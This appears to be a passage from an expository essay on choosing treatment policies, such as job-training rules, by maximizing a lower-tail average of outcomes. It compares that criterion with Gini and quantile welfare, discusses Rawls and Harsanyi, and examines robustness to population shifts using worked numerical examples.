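They also give an example with hidden groups. The data come from several groups, each scattered around its own centre, and an analyst has to choose one point to represent everyone. The loss for each case is half its squared distance from that point. At $\alpha=1$ the best point is the average of the centres weighted by group size, so a small group hardly affects it. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, the best point approaches the one that minimizes the distance to the farthest centre, even though the analyst never learns who belongs to which group.

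This protection can be much more cautious than the real groups require. Suppose that, under policy A, the five men among the ten applicants earn 1, 6, 9, 12 and 18, and the five women earn 2, 8, 10, 14 and 20. The men average 9.2 and the women 10.8. If the target population differs only in its mix of men and women, the average can't fall below 9.2. Yet the lower-tail average at $\alpha=0.5$ is 5.2, because the poorest half includes the poorest people of both sexes. Duchi and Namkoong acknowledge that their approach is more conservative than methods that use known groups. An office that knows which differences to expect can get a higher guarantee by protecting against only those differences.

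### One set for every policy

Before we can say that maximizing the tail average is planning for the worst population, we have to resolve a technical problem, which is that the set of possible populations depends on the policy. Fan and colleagues centre their set on the distribution of outcomes under the policy $\pi$. Qi, Pang and Liu (2019), in *Estimating Individualized Decision Rules with Tail Controls*, prove the duality with a cap on the joint density ratio of covariates and outcomes, but they also start from the distribution that holds when treatment follows the rule. If the set changed with the office's choice of policy, it would be odd to call its members the populations the office might face.

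The solution is to describe people by things that don't depend on the policy. Let $P$ be the joint distribution of $(X,Y(0),Y(1))$, a person's covariates and both of her potential outcomes, and let $\mathcal Q_\alpha$ contain every population whose density ratio to $P$ is at most $1/\alpha$. Each policy's outcome $Y(\pi)$ is a function of these three quantities. The first half of the proof used only the cap and the fact that the ratios average 1, so it works for any population in $\mathcal Q_\alpha$ and any policy. In the second half, the worst-case ratio $L^*$ depends only on $Y(\pi)$, so the population it describes belongs to $\mathcal Q_\alpha$ as well. Therefore

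$$\max_{\pi\in\Pi}W_\alpha(\pi)=\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\min_{Q\in\mathcal Q_\alpha}\mathbb E_Q[Y(\pi)],$$

with the same set for every policy.

Which population is worst can depend on the policy. Suppose the three applicants who earn 1, 2 and 6 under policy A would earn 11, 11 and 10 under policy B, and the three who earn 4, 5 and 6 under B would earn 20, 18 and 14 under A. The worst population for A has a mean of 2.4 under A and 10.8 under B. The worst population for B has a mean of 4.8 under B and 18 under A. An office that maximizes the tail average chooses B because 4.8 is more than 2.4, although the two means come from different populations and A would be far better in one of them. Comparing these guaranteed means makes sense if the office must choose before it knows the population. If it could see the population first, it should pick the policy with the higher mean there.

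The office could never confirm this pairing of outcomes, but it can still calculate the guarantee because the lowest mean of each policy depends only on the distribution of $Y(\pi)$. It doesn't need to know whether the worst population for one policy would do well under another.

Preferring the better guarantee is partly a matter of taste. Kuhn and colleagues relate such max-min rules to *ambiguity aversion*, a preference for known odds over unknown ones. In Daniel Ellsberg's thought experiment, many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls than on an urn with an unknown mix, even though the unknown mix may offer equal or better odds. In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler developed this attitude into a theory of choice in which people judge each option by its lowest expected utility over a set of probability distributions.

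### What lies outside the set

The adversary can only reweight cases that the study population contains. Nobody in the study population earns less than 1 under policy A, so no population in the set averages less than 1, however small $\alpha$ is. If a recession leaves some applicants with nothing, the new population is outside the set at every tail level. Mo and colleagues formally make the same restriction by assuming that the target population stays within the range of cases in the study population. An office that calculates the tail average directly from a sample is limited further, because it can reweight only the people in that sample. Duchi and Namkoong note that Wasserstein sets, which limit how far cases may move rather than how much weight they may gain, can include unseen cases but are harder to compute with.

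A much milder change can also put a population outside the set. Suppose outcomes under a policy follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that in the target population the whole curve moves down by 0.1. The density ratio at outcome $y$ is

$$L(y)=e^{-0.1y-0.005},$$

which grows without limit as $y$ falls. No cap can contain it, so the shifted population is outside the set for every $\alpha$. The same is true if the curve moves up by 0.1, which makes everyone better off, because the ratio then grows without limit at the top.

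Mo and colleagues show how this depends on the kind of limit. They cap an average of the $k$-th power of the density ratio, $\big(\mathbb E[L^k]\big)^{1/k}\le c$, for normally distributed covariates. A population whose mean has moved by a distance $\mu$, in standard deviations, satisfies the cap if and only if

$$\mu^2\le\frac{2\log c}{k-1}.$$

With $k=2$ and $c=20$, this allows shifts of up to about 2.4 standard deviations. As $k$ grows, the average gives more weight to the largest ratios, and the permitted shift shrinks to zero. The lower-tail average is the limiting case, which caps the largest ratio.

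This is a minor problem in practice. For a shift of 0.1 and $\alpha=0.25$, the ratio exceeds 4 only for outcomes more than 13.9 standard deviations below the mean, and no one will have an outcome that low. If we cut off both curves at three standard deviations on either side of zero, the ratio never exceeds about 1.34, and the shifted population is in the set for any $\alpha$ up to 0.74.

More importantly, a population outside the set can still do better than the guarantee. The lower-tail average of the standard normal distribution at $\alpha=0.25$ is $-1.27$. Shifting the distribution down by 0.1 gives a mean of $-0.1$, far above that. Even after a downward shift of one standard deviation, when 19% of people in the target population have a ratio above the cap, the mean is $-1$ and the guarantee holds. It fails only when the shift exceeds 1.27. The theorem does not ensure that the guarantee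 holds for a population outside the set, and the result there depends on which cases gained too much weight.

For the ten applicants at $\alpha=0.25$, the cap is 4 and the guarantee under policy A is 2.4. A population split equally between the people who earn 6 and 8 gives each of them a ratio of 5, which breaks the cap, but its average is 7, well above the guarantee. A population split equally between the people who earn 1 and 2 has the same ratios, and its average is 1.5, which is below the guarantee.

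Repeating the first half of the proof, but keeping track of any weight above the cap, shows how far below the guarantee a population can fall. If the target population contains no cases that are missing from the study population, then

$$\mathbb E_Q[Y(\pi)]\;\ge\;W_\alpha(\pi)-\mathbb E\Big[\max\big(L-\tfrac1\alpha,0\big)\,\max\big(q-Y(\pi),0\big)\Big].$$

The last term multiplies each person's excess weight by how far she is below the cutoff. The people who earn 6 and 8 add nothing to it, because neither is below the cutoff of 6. The people who earn 1 and 2 add $0.1\times5+0.1\times4=0.9$, and subtracting this from 2.4 gives the average of 1.5. So excess weight weakens the guarantee only when it falls on people below the cutoff, and weakens it most when it falls on the poorest.

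The harm is large in the second town. With $\alpha=0.4$ the cap is 2.5, but the long-term unemployed have a ratio of 3.5 there, which exceeds the cap by 1, so the town is outside the set. Without training, they earn $6,000 less than the cutoff, and they make up a fifth of the study population. The guarantee of $7,000 can therefore exceed average earnings by up to $1\times0.2\times6{,}000=1{,}200$ dollars, and it does exceed them by that much, since the average in the second town is $5,800. With training, the guarantee is $6,750 and the average is $5,050. An office that planned with $\alpha=0.4$ would underestimate how badly people could do, but it would still train no one, which is the better choice in the second town too.

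## What the criterion values and whom it ignores

Maximizing the tail average protects an office against a change in its population, but it also commits the office to a view of fairness. Even if the population never changes, someone has to decide how much an extra dollar for the worst-off people counts compared with one for the best-off.

### A weight for every rank

Economists express such decisions with a *rank-dependent* welfare function, which multiplies each person's outcome by a weight that depends only on her place in the line:

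$$W(\pi)=\int_0^1 q_\pi(t)\,\omega(t)\,dt.$$

Here $q_\pi(t)$ is the quantile, as before, and $\omega(t)$ is the weight at rank $t$. The weights average 1. Several well-known criteria differ only in their weights:

| Criterion | Weight at rank $t$ |
|---|---|
| Mean | 1 everywhere |
| Gini welfare | $2(1-t)$, falling from 2 at the bottom to 0 at the top |
| Lower-tail average | $1/\alpha$ up to rank $\alpha$, then 0 |
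| Quantile (a limiting case) | everything on rank $\alpha$ |

In *Equality-Minded Treatment Choice*, Kitagawa and Tetenov (2018) worked out how to learn policies from data when the weights fall from the worst-off to the best-off. Their main example is the Gini welfare function, which is the mean times one minus the Gini index. The Gini index, a common measure of inequality, is 0 when everyone has the same and close to 1 when one person in a large population has everything.

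For the ten applicants, the Gini weights fall from 0.19 for the lowest earner to 0.17 for the next, and down to 0.01 for the highest. Gini welfare, in thousands of dollars, is 6.64 under policy A and 6.80 under policy B. Policy A has the higher mean, but B has slightly higher welfare because its Gini index is about 0.17, compared with about 0.34 for A.

Gini welfare is itself an average of tail averages, as Fan and colleagues point out:

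$$W_{\text{Gini}}(\pi)=2\int_0^1 \alpha\,W_\alpha(\pi)\,d\alpha .$$

This follows because $\alpha W_\alpha(\pi)$ is the integral of the quantiles from 0 to $\alpha$. The person at rank $t$ is included in that integral for every $\alpha$ between $t$ and 1, so her total weight is $2(1-t)$. The formula gives more weight to larger tail levels, and the weighted average level is 2/3. That explains the close result in the example, where B is better below $\alpha\approx0.733$ and worse above it.

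An office that cares more about the bottom can use the *extended Gini* weights $(k-1)(1-t)^{k-2}$. Setting $k=2$ gives the mean and $k=3$ gives ordinary Gini welfare. For $k>2$, Fan and colleagues show that

$$W_k(\pi)=(k-1)(k-2)\int_0^1 \alpha(1-\alpha)^{k-3}\,W_\alpha(\pi)\,d\alpha .$$

The average tail level in this mixture is $2/k$, so an office that chooses $k=8$ looks, on average, at the poorest quarter. Any weights that never rise with rank can be built by mixing tail averages. So if two offices use such weights but disagree about a policy, they disagree about which tail levels matter most.

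The quantile doesn't belong to this family, because it ignores the people below it as well as the people above. *Quantile-Optimal Treatment Regimes* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) proposed choosing the policy that maximizes a chosen quantile. In its made-up example, the treatment raises the average outcome for people with a low value of a covariate but also makes outcomes more variable. The mean-optimal rule treats people whose covariate is at most 0.6. Compared with treating nobody, it raises the mean from 1.50 to 2.40 but lowers the 0.10-quantile from 0.16 to −0.03. Treating only people at or below 0.2 raises that quantile to 0.33 and still gives a mean of 2.00.

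A low quantile can reveal damage that the mean hides. *Successive classification learning for estimating quantile optimal treatment regimes* (2025), which develops a newer way to find quantile-optimal policies, defines the quantile by the share of people who do better than it. Raising the 0.25-quantile therefore means raising the level that about three-quarters of people exceed. But the quantile, like value-at-risk, does not depend on how far the other quarter fall below that level.

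Fan and colleagues compared all four criteria on nearly the same example, with $\alpha=0.1$ for the quantile and the tail average. The policy that maximized the tail average gave the most tightly bunched outcomes, followed by the quantile, Gini and mean policies. The tail-average policy produced the fewest very bad outcomes and the fewest very good ones.

### Transfers that count and transfers that don't

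The standard test of whether a welfare function favours equality is the *Pigou–Dalton principle of transfers*. It holds that taking money from a richer person and giving it to a poorer one is an improvement, as long as their ranks don't change. Here is what three transfers of $500 do to the scores of policy A:

| From | To | Mean | Gini welfare | 0.5-quantile | Tail average, $\alpha=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
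| $9,000 earner | $1,000 earner | 0 | +$40 | −$500 | 0 |
| $20,000 earner | $1,000 earner | 0 | +$90 | 0 | +$100 |
| $20,000 earner | $10,000 earner | 0 | +$40 | 0 | 0 |

The $9,000 earner is the fifth of ten, so she and the $1,000 earner are both in the bottom half. Both have a weight of 2, so moving money between them does not change the tail average. A transfer raises the tail average only when it moves money from someone above the cutoff to someone below it. The quantile does worse, since it falls when the $9,000 earner gives money to the poorest person in the group.

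Fan and colleagues conclude that the tail average doesn't satisfy the principle, because they require every transfer from richer to poorer to raise the score. Kitagawa and Tetenov state a weaker condition, that the weights never rise with rank, and the tail average meets it. The two conditions differ only in whether a transfer may leave the score unchanged. The tail average never counts a transfer from richer to poorer as a loss, but an office that relies on it may have no reason to help someone with $1,000 rather than someone with $9,000.

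### Between the mean and the worst-off person

The tail average lies between two old answers to what a fair society would maximize. The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls both imagined people choosing the rules of their society without knowing their place in it. Harsanyi held that a rational person would treat every place as equally likely and so choose the rules with the highest average utility. Rawls instead defended the *difference principle*, under which inequalities must bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. Someone who maximizes the tail average chooses as if she were certain to land in the bottom fraction $\alpha$ and equally likely to land anywhere within it.

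Fan and colleagues say that their criterion aligns with the difference principle when $\alpha$ is small. Rawls's own version may be closer to a moderate $\alpha$. As Tungodden and Vallentyne (2006), in *Who are the least advantaged*, explain, most writers read him as giving priority to the single worst-off person, but he described a "limited aggregative principle" that considers a whole group. He suggested defining the group as people with less than half the median income, or with no more than unskilled workers have, and admitted that any choice would be partly ad hoc. (These definitions differ from a fixed share in one respect. A good policy could lift everyone above half the median, whereas there will always be a poorest quarter.)

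Tungodden and Vallentyne prove that under some natural definitions of the worse-off group, such as everyone below the average, anyone who gives the group absolute priority and ranks outcomes consistently can never prefer an outcome in which the worst-off person has less. This leaves almost no room for trade-offs within the group. Their proof requires that making the richest person rich enough can bring everyone else into the group. That can't happen when the group is a fixed share of the population, so the proof doesn't apply to the tail average.

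The tail average allows the poorest to lose. In the invented town, where the office must train everyone or no one, the average for the poorest 60% is $8,000 without training and about $8,167 with it. An office that sets $\alpha=0.6$ would therefore train everyone, and the long-term unemployed would lose $1,500 each. This conflicts with reciprocity, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence* identifies as Rawls's main reason for the difference principle: better-off people should not gain at the expense of worse-off people. An office that uses the tail average respects reciprocity only towards the bottom group as a whole.

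Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, attacked the *maximin* rule, under which a person judges every option by its worst possible result. Suppose someone in New York can keep a dull job there or fly to Chicago for an excellent one. The plane might crash, so under maximin she must stay, however unlikely a crash is. Harsanyi objected that her choice shouldn't depend entirely on an event she considers extremely unlikely.

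This complaint does not apply when $\alpha$ is positive. Score death as 0, the New York job as 50 and the Chicago job as 100, and suppose a crash has probability $p$. If $p$ is less than $\alpha$, the tail average for Chicago is $100(1-p/\alpha)$, as though a crash were $1/\alpha$ times as likely as it is. With $\alpha=0.05$ she flies unless $p$ is more than 2.5%, whereas someone who maximizes the mean would fly unless $p$ were more than 50%. The tail average is much more cautious than the mean, but a negligible crash risk barely changes it.

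Harsanyi also objected that maximin gives the worst-off absolute priority, even over people who would gain far more. In his example, a doctor has enough antibiotic for one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, while the other is dying of cancer and would live only a few months longer with the drug. Harsanyi says the difference principle would give it to the cancer patient. This case doesn't count against the tail average if the outcome is how long each patient lives. Whoever goes without the drug dies almost at once, so the worst outcome is the same either way. At $\alpha=0.5$ the two choices tie, and at any higher level treating the healthier patient is better. Harsanyi's conclusion depends on counting the cancer patient as the worse-off person whatever the doctor does.

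In Harsanyi's other example, society can either teach advanced mathematics to a brilliant student or give a severely disabled person training that would achieve very little, such as teaching him to tie his shoelaces. The disabled person is worse off either way, so at any $\alpha$ up to 0.5 the tail average favours the training, however small the gain. Rawls replied that the difference principle applies to a society's main institutions, not to small decisions. Harsanyi answered that scale doesn't matter to his examples, since a government also has to divide medical and educational resources among hundreds of thousands of people. Drug policies and training programmes are decisions of this kind, so an office that uses the tail average can't rely on Rawls's reply.

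Harsanyi conceded that maximin is a useful approximation in practical work, for example on income taxes, because an analyst can apply it without knowing exactly how much people value money. The tail average has the same advantage.

### Large losses above the cutoff

The problem of absolute priority remains for everyone above the cutoff. Under policy A with $\alpha=0.25$, suppose the office could give the poorest applicant one more dollar by cutting the earnings of the seven highest earners to $6,000 each. The seven would lose $49,000 in total, but the tail average would rise by 40 cents, so the office would do it. It would refuse only if the losses took people below the cutoff.

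Real policies also show the trade-off. Fan and colleagues analysed an American experiment, the National Job Training Partnership Act Study, with 9,223 applicants. They considered rules that base training on a linear score of education and earlier earnings, and estimated earnings over the next 30 months:

| Rule that maximizes | Average, poorest quarter | Average, everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Tail average, $\alpha=0.25$ | $531 | $15,773 |
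| Mean | $453 | $16,673 |

Fan and colleagues emphasize the percentages. The mean-optimal rule costs the poorest quarter 14.6% of their earnings, while the tail-optimal rule lowers overall average earnings by only 5.4%. They advise policymakers who want more equality to use a small $\alpha$, such as 0.25 or 0.3. In dollars, though, the poorest quarter gain an average of $78 each under the tail-optimal rule, while the other three-quarters lose about $1,226 each. Each dollar the poorest quarter gain therefore costs the others a total of about $47, and someone who cares a great deal about the poor could still reject that exchange. Even the $78 is uncertain, because each of the two estimates for the poorest quarter has a standard error of more than $40.

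One defence of the mean is that a government can raise total income first and share it out afterwards. In the invented town, training everyone raises total earnings by $500,000, because the recently employed gain $800,000 and the long-term unemployed lose $300,000. If the city could use part of the gain to repay the loss, it should train everyone. Kitagawa and Tetenov accept this argument and offer their method for cases in which redistribution after the treatment isn't feasible. That is often true of a single programme, since a job-training office can rarely tax its successful graduates, but it is less plausible for a national government.

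Another option is to maximize the mean subject to a guaranteed minimum, which Rawls called *restricted utility*. He admitted that it was much harder to argue against than plain utilitarianism. One of his objections was that people would keep disagreeing about how high the minimum should be, and this also applies to the choice of $\alpha$. At $\alpha=0.25$, a person just below the cutoff has a weight of 4 and a person just above it has a weight of 0, although their earnings may differ by a dollar. Gini weights avoid this jump because they decline smoothly.

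### The worst-off change with the policy

Who is in the bottom group depends on the policy. Suppose the office in the invented town can train the recently employed separately and sets $\alpha=0.2$. As long as the long-term unemployed earn $4,000, training the recently employed doesn't change the tail average. If a new scheme raised the earnings of the long-term unemployed to $12,000, the recently employed would become the worst-off, and training them would raise the tail average from $10,000 to $11,000. Kitagawa and Tetenov note that under rank-dependent welfare in general, the best treatment for one group can depend on what the others get, so an analyst can't solve the problem one group at a time.

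Fan and colleagues call their approach group-agnostic. It doesn't require anyone to define groups, so it gives no named group any protection. In the earlier example, the five women among the ten applicants average $10,800 under policy A and the five men average $9,200. Suppose another policy produced the same ten earnings but gave the five lowest to the women. Their average would fall to $5,200 and the men's would rise to $14,800, yet the tail average would stay the same at every $\alpha$. An office with a duty to a particular group needs a separate constraint for that group.

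The criterion also ignores whether a policy harms particular individuals. Suppose half of the people without training earn $4,000 and half earn $10,000, and the same is true of people with training. The training may have had no effect on anyone, or it may have raised half of the people's earnings by $6,000 and lowered the other half's by the same amount. The tail average is the same in both cases, and so are the data, since nobody observes both of a person's potential outcomes.

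Cui and Han (2025), in *Policy Learning with Distributional Welfare*, address harm directly by using quantiles of the individual treatment effects. They call a policymaker prudent if she picks a low quantile, such as 0.25, and so treats people with given covariates only if about three-quarters or more of them would gain. They call one who picks a high quantile negligent, because she may treat a group in which most people would lose. Since the data don't reveal individual effects, Cui and Han choose the policy that minimizes the largest regret across all pairings of potential outcomes that fit the data. Their criterion has the opposite weakness, because it gives a well-paid applicant who would lose $500 as much protection as a poor one who would lose the same amount.

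### A dominance constraint and a tie-break

Fan and colleagues credit an anonymous editor with a remedy for losses above the cutoff. The office maximizes the tail average, but only over policies that satisfy

$$F_\pi(y)\le F_0(y)\quad\text{for every }y,$$

where $F_\pi(y)$ is the share of people with an outcome of $y$ or less under the policy, and $F_0(y)$ is that share when nobody gets the treatment. This condition is *first-order stochastic dominance*. It means that the outcome at every rank must be at least as high as it would be without treatment. In the invented town, training everyone violates it, because the bottom fifth of the line would fall from $4,000 to $2,500. Training only the recently employed satisfies it.

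The constraint is strict. If policy A described what happens without treatment, the office couldn't adopt policy B, which doubles the earnings of the poorest quarter, because the highest earner would get $11,000 instead of $20,000. The constraint also compares earnings at each rank rather than each person's earnings, so it would allow the policy that makes everyone trade places. Fan and colleagues leave a full analysis to future work.

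They also recommend breaking ties by the mean. In the town with $\alpha=0.2$, training only the recently employed and training no one both have a tail average of $4,000, but the first policy gives 800 people an extra $1,000, so the tie-break selects it. However, the tie-break applies only when the scores are exactly equal. In a sample, a difference of a few cents in the estimated tail average would override an $800 gain in the mean. An office that finds this unacceptable could maximize a weighted average, for example 90% tail average and 10% mean, so that everyone has positive weight.

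## Which shifts are covered: outcomes, covariates and other sets

So far the office has averaged the lowest earnings among its applicants. This protects it against any change of population that keeps every density ratio at or below $1/\alpha$, whether the change affects who applies, how applicants fare, or both. If the office expects only one of the two to change, it can get a higher guarantee by averaging a different tail.

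### Three tails in one example

Suppose half of the applicants have a high school diploma, and the office knows nothing else about them. Under one policy, an applicant with a diploma earns either $5,000 or $15,000 next year, with equal probability. An applicant without one earns either nothing or $12,000, with equal probability. Average earnings are $8,000. The office sets $\alpha=0.25$, so no density ratio may exceed 4.

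The *pooled tail* is the lower-tail average of everyone's outcomes, as in the previous sections. The worst-off quarter are the applicants without a diploma who earn nothing, so the pooled tail is $0. To reach this population, the adversary replaces every diploma holder with someone who has no diploma, which doubles the weight of the people without one, and makes all of them unlucky, which doubles the weight of the unlucky ones again. The density ratio is $2\times2=4$, exactly the cap. Qi and colleagues write their limit as a cap on the product of a covariate ratio and an outcome ratio, so a small change in one leaves room for a large change in the other.

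The *tail of expected outcomes* replaces each applicant's earnings with the average for people who have the same covariates, then averages the lowest quarter of these values. Here the average is $10,000 for applicants with a diploma and $6,000 for those without, and the lowest quarter all have $6,000. The adversary can change the mix of applicants but not the distribution of earnings among people with the same covariates, so the worst case is a town where no one has a diploma.

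The *within-group tail* averages the worst quarter of outcomes among people with the same covariates, then averages the results over the existing mix of applicants. The worst quarter averages $5,000 among diploma holders and $0 among the others, and each group makes up half of the applicants, so the within-group tail is $2,500. Here the adversary has to keep that mix, but it can draw everyone in each group from the group's worst quarter.

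Let $m_\pi(x)$ be the mean of $Y(\pi)$ among people with covariates $x$, and let $T_\pi(x)$ be the lower-tail average of $Y(\pi)$ among the same people. The pooled tail is $W_\alpha(\pi)$, the tail of expected outcomes is the lower-tail average of $m_\pi(X)$, and the within-group tail is $\mathbb E[T_\pi(X)]$.

The three tails also value people differently. Here is what happens to each score if one kind of applicant, a quarter of the total, gets an extra $1,000:

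| Who gets $1,000 more | Mean | Pooled tail | Tail of expected outcomes | Within-group tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No diploma, earns nothing | +$250 | +$1,000 | +$500 | +$500 |
| Diploma, earns $5,000 | +$250 | 0 | 0 | +$500 |
| No diploma, earns $12,000 | +$250 | 0 | +$500 | 0 |
| Diploma, earns $15,000 | +$250 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The within-group tail gives an unlucky diploma holder the same weight as an unlucky person without a diploma, even though the diploma holder earns $5,000 more. The tail of expected outcomes weights everyone in the poorer group equally, including those who do well. Only the pooled tail measures how the worst-off people fare, so an office that adopted the criterion out of concern for them can't switch to another tail just because that tail gives a higher guarantee.

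### Why the pooled tail is never the highest

The pooled tail can't exceed either of the other two, because the lower-tail average is the lowest mean over the risk envelope.

By that fact, the lower-tail average of the expected outcomes $m_\pi(X)$ is the lowest value of $\mathbb E[L(X)\,m_\pi(X)]$ over ratios $L(X)$ in the envelope that depend only on the covariates. Since such a ratio is the same for everyone with covariates $x$, $\mathbb E[L(X)\,m_\pi(X)]=\mathbb E[L(X)\,Y(\pi)]$. The lower-tail average is therefore the minimum of $\mathbb E[L\,Y(\pi)]$ over part of the envelope, while the pooled tail is the minimum over all of it.

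For the within-group tail, the adversary picks the worst-case ratio separately for each $x$. Each ratio must lie between 0 and $1/\alpha$ and average 1 among people with those covariates. The combined ratios then average 1 over the whole population, so they also belong to the envelope. The pooled tail is again the minimum over a larger set, which completes the proof.

Either the tail of expected outcomes or the within-group tail can be the lower of the two. If the covariates predicted earnings perfectly, everyone with the same record would earn the same, so the within-group tail would equal the mean and the tail of expected outcomes would equal the pooled tail. If the covariates predicted nothing, the within-group tail would equal the pooled tail and the tail of expected outcomes would equal the mean. If the office in the example started to record a further fact that fully explained who earns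 $0 and who earns $12,000, and likewise explained earnings among the diploma holders, the tail of expected outcomes would fall from $6,000 to $0 and the within-group tail would rise from $2,500 to $8,000, although nobody's earnings had changed. So "only the covariates will change" is a much weaker assumption for an office with detailed records than for one with little information.

### When only the covariates change

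Mo and colleagues work with covariate shifts, but they apply the worst case to a rule's advantage over the opposite rule, which treats everyone the first would leave untreated and vice versa. In a fixed population, this advantage ranks rules in the same way as the mean outcome, but its worst case may rank them differently.

Suppose that, in the example, the opposite rule would give diploma holders $9,000 on average and the others nothing. The policy's advantage is then $1,000 for diploma holders and $6,000 for the others. The population with the smallest advantage therefore consists entirely of diploma holders, although the population with the lowest earnings still has none. The criterion of Mo and colleagues would thus protect the policy's advantage among diploma holders, the better-off half.

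In return, only the effect of the treatment has to stay the same. If a recession cut every applicant's earnings by $2,000, with or without training, a guarantee of $6,000 would fail in a town where nobody had a diploma, but the guaranteed advantage would still hold. Mo and colleagues show that even the effects may change, as long as no group's effect changes sign and the combined change in weights and effects stays within the limit. An office that wants to know whether its rule is the right choice may prefer a guaranteed advantage, but one that wants to know how poor people could become needs the tail of expected outcomes.

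### When only the outcomes change

People who volunteer for a drug trial may differ from other patients in unrecorded ways, and Lei, Sahoo and Wager (2023), in *Policy Learning under Biased Sample Selection*, give antidepressant trials as an example. They let covariates affect the chance of being in the study in any way, but they limit the effect of everything else. For people with covariates $x$, the chance of selection given their potential outcomes, divided by the chance given $x$ alone, must lie between $1/\Gamma$ and $\Gamma$, where $\Gamma\ge1$ is a number the researcher chooses.

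By Bayes' rule, the density ratio among people with covariates $x$ then also lies between $1/\Gamma$ and $\Gamma$. This limit has a floor as well as a cap, so the adversary can't remove anyone completely. It has to give everyone a weight of $1/\Gamma$, and it adds the remaining weight to the people with the lowest outcomes. Each of them can take up to $\Gamma-1/\Gamma$ more, which is enough for a fraction $1/(\Gamma+1)$ of the group. The lowest possible mean under treatment $a$ is

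$$\frac1\Gamma\,\mathbb E[Y(a)\mid X=x]+\Big(1-\frac1\Gamma\Big)\,T_a(x),$$

where $T_a(x)$ is the lower-tail average of $Y(a)$ among people with covariates $x$, at tail level $1/(\Gamma+1)$. (Lei and colleagues write the result with the mean above the quantile, which comes to the same thing.)

With $\Gamma=3$ the tail level is 0.25. In the example, diploma holders would average at least $\tfrac13\times10{,}000+\tfrac23\times5{,}000\approx\$6{,}667$, and the others at least $2,000. These bounds average about $4,333 over the existing mix, compared with $2,500 with a cap but no floor.

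Lei and colleagues' rule is to treat people with covariates $x$ if their lowest mean outcome with treatment is at least as high as their lowest mean outcome without it. This can lead to more treatment than the mean-optimal rule, because outcomes without treatment may have the worse tail. They also criticize scoring policies by the lowest mean, since it can depend on populations in which every policy does badly. As alternatives, they consider the lowest gain over the current policy, which makes the office slow to change policy, and the largest regret.

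A rule with no floor appears in work unrelated to changing populations. In *Distribution-First Framework for Learning Risk-Sensitive Individualized Treatment Rules*, Fang, Chen and Liu (2026) estimate the whole distribution of a patient's outcome under each treatment, given the patient's covariates, and recommend the treatment with the best score. One of their scores, meant for patients who want to avoid a bad result, is the lower-tail average. They judge a rule by its average score over patients, which in this case is the within-group tail. By the argument above, the rule based on this score also protects against any outcome shift in which no density ratio within a group exceeds $1/\alpha$.

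An example from Qi and colleagues shows the difference from covariate shift. One of two treatments gives men a mean outcome that is higher by 0.1 but a much wider spread, and the other treatment does the same for women. Changing the proportions of men and women can't make each sex's riskier treatment worse on average, because its mean is higher for both sexes. An office that fears only covariate shift will therefore choose it. The steadier treatment has the better tail within each group. It also has the better pooled tail, since the outcomes under that choice have the same distribution for both sexes.

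### Are joint sets too conservative?

The argument for guarding against every kind of shift at once is that a decision maker may know very little about where a policy will be used. *Distributionally Robust Batch Contextual Bandits* (Si, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes an American firm about to start recommending products in Europe. Its new customers will differ in age and income, and in tastes that depend on culture, politics or other factors the firm never recorded. Si and colleagues call this an "unknown unknown" and allow any joint change up to a certain size.

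This caution can sacrifice a lot of welfare. Suppose the office in the example could instead adopt a policy that guarantees every applicant $2,000 in earnings. The pooled tail is $2,000 under the new policy and $0 under the old one, so the office would switch. Yet within the cap, the old policy averages at least $6,000 under any covariate shift and at least $2,500 under any outcome shift. It can do worse than the new policy only if the mix of applicants and their luck change together.

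Lei and colleagues give three reasons why joint sets are too conservative. The first, which Wang and colleagues also give, is that a decision maker can usually see the target population's covariates in advance. This is reasonable for an office that can look at its applicants, but less so for a legislature writing eligibility rules for the next decade. The second is that covariate shift doesn't change the best policy when the rules are unrestricted, but this doesn't help an office that has to use a simple rule. The third is that joint sets gave cautious policies that performed worse in experiments.

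Wang and colleagues, who hold the covariates fixed, limit how far outcomes can move among people with the same covariates. Their measure of distance is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average of the logarithm of the density ratio over the target population:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb E_Q\Big[\log\frac{dQ}{dP}\Big].$$

At each covariate value $x$, the new distribution of outcomes may diverge from the old one by at most $\delta$. The policy's score is its lowest mean outcome at each $x$ under these shifts, averaged over the existing covariates.

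The divergence obeys a chain rule. The joint divergence is the divergence between the covariate distributions plus the average divergence between the outcome distributions given covariates. With the covariates fixed, every population that Wang and colleagues allow is therefore also in the joint set with the same $\delta$, so their guarantee can't be lower. In the example with $\delta=0.2$, the lowest means are:

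| What may change | Lowest mean |
|---|---|
| Covariates only | $6,780 |
| Outcomes only | $4,640 |
| Both, with a joint limit | $4,320 |

Fixing the covariates raises the guarantee by only $320 here. Having a diploma explains about 12% of the variance in earnings, so the adversary gains little from changing the share of people with diplomas and uses most of its allowance on outcomes. The gap would be larger if the covariates explained more. How conservative a joint set is therefore depends on the data, and an office can find out by calculating both guarantees.

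Mu, Chandak and colleagues (2022), in *Factored DRO*, take a position in between by setting separate limits on how much the covariates and the outcomes can change. The outcome limit applies to each kind of person under each action. If both limits are 0.1 in the example, the lowest mean is $4,610. By the chain rule, all the populations these limits allow lie in the joint set with limit 0.2, whose lowest mean was $4,320. Mu and colleagues add that with yes-or-no outcomes a joint set may not change the choice of policy. Their approach requires choosing two limits, and experts who can't agree on one may find it no easier to agree on two.

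### The tail of treatment effects

The tails so far concern how people fare under a policy. Kallus (2022), in *Treatment Effect Risk*, instead studies the people whom a treatment harms most. The lower-tail average of individual treatment effects at $\alpha=0.1$ is the average effect on the worst-affected tenth of people.

Unfortunately the data don't determine this number, because nobody has both outcomes. Kallus gives an example in which the two potential outcomes are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and correlation $\rho$. The average effect on the worst-affected tenth is

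$$\bar\tau-1.75\sqrt{2-2\rho},$$

where $\bar\tau$ is the average effect on everyone. If $\rho=1$, training has the same effect on each person, and the tail equals $\bar\tau$. If $\rho=-1$, the tail is 3.5 lower. A perfect experiment would give the same data in both cases.

The data do give an upper bound on the tail of individual effects. Let $\tau(x)$ be the average effect among people with covariates $x$, which an experiment can estimate. Kallus proves that the tail of individual effects is never above the tail of $\tau(X)$, and that these group averages alone can't give a tighter bound. The bound is the inequality between the pooled tail and the tail of expected outcomes, applied to effects instead of outcomes.

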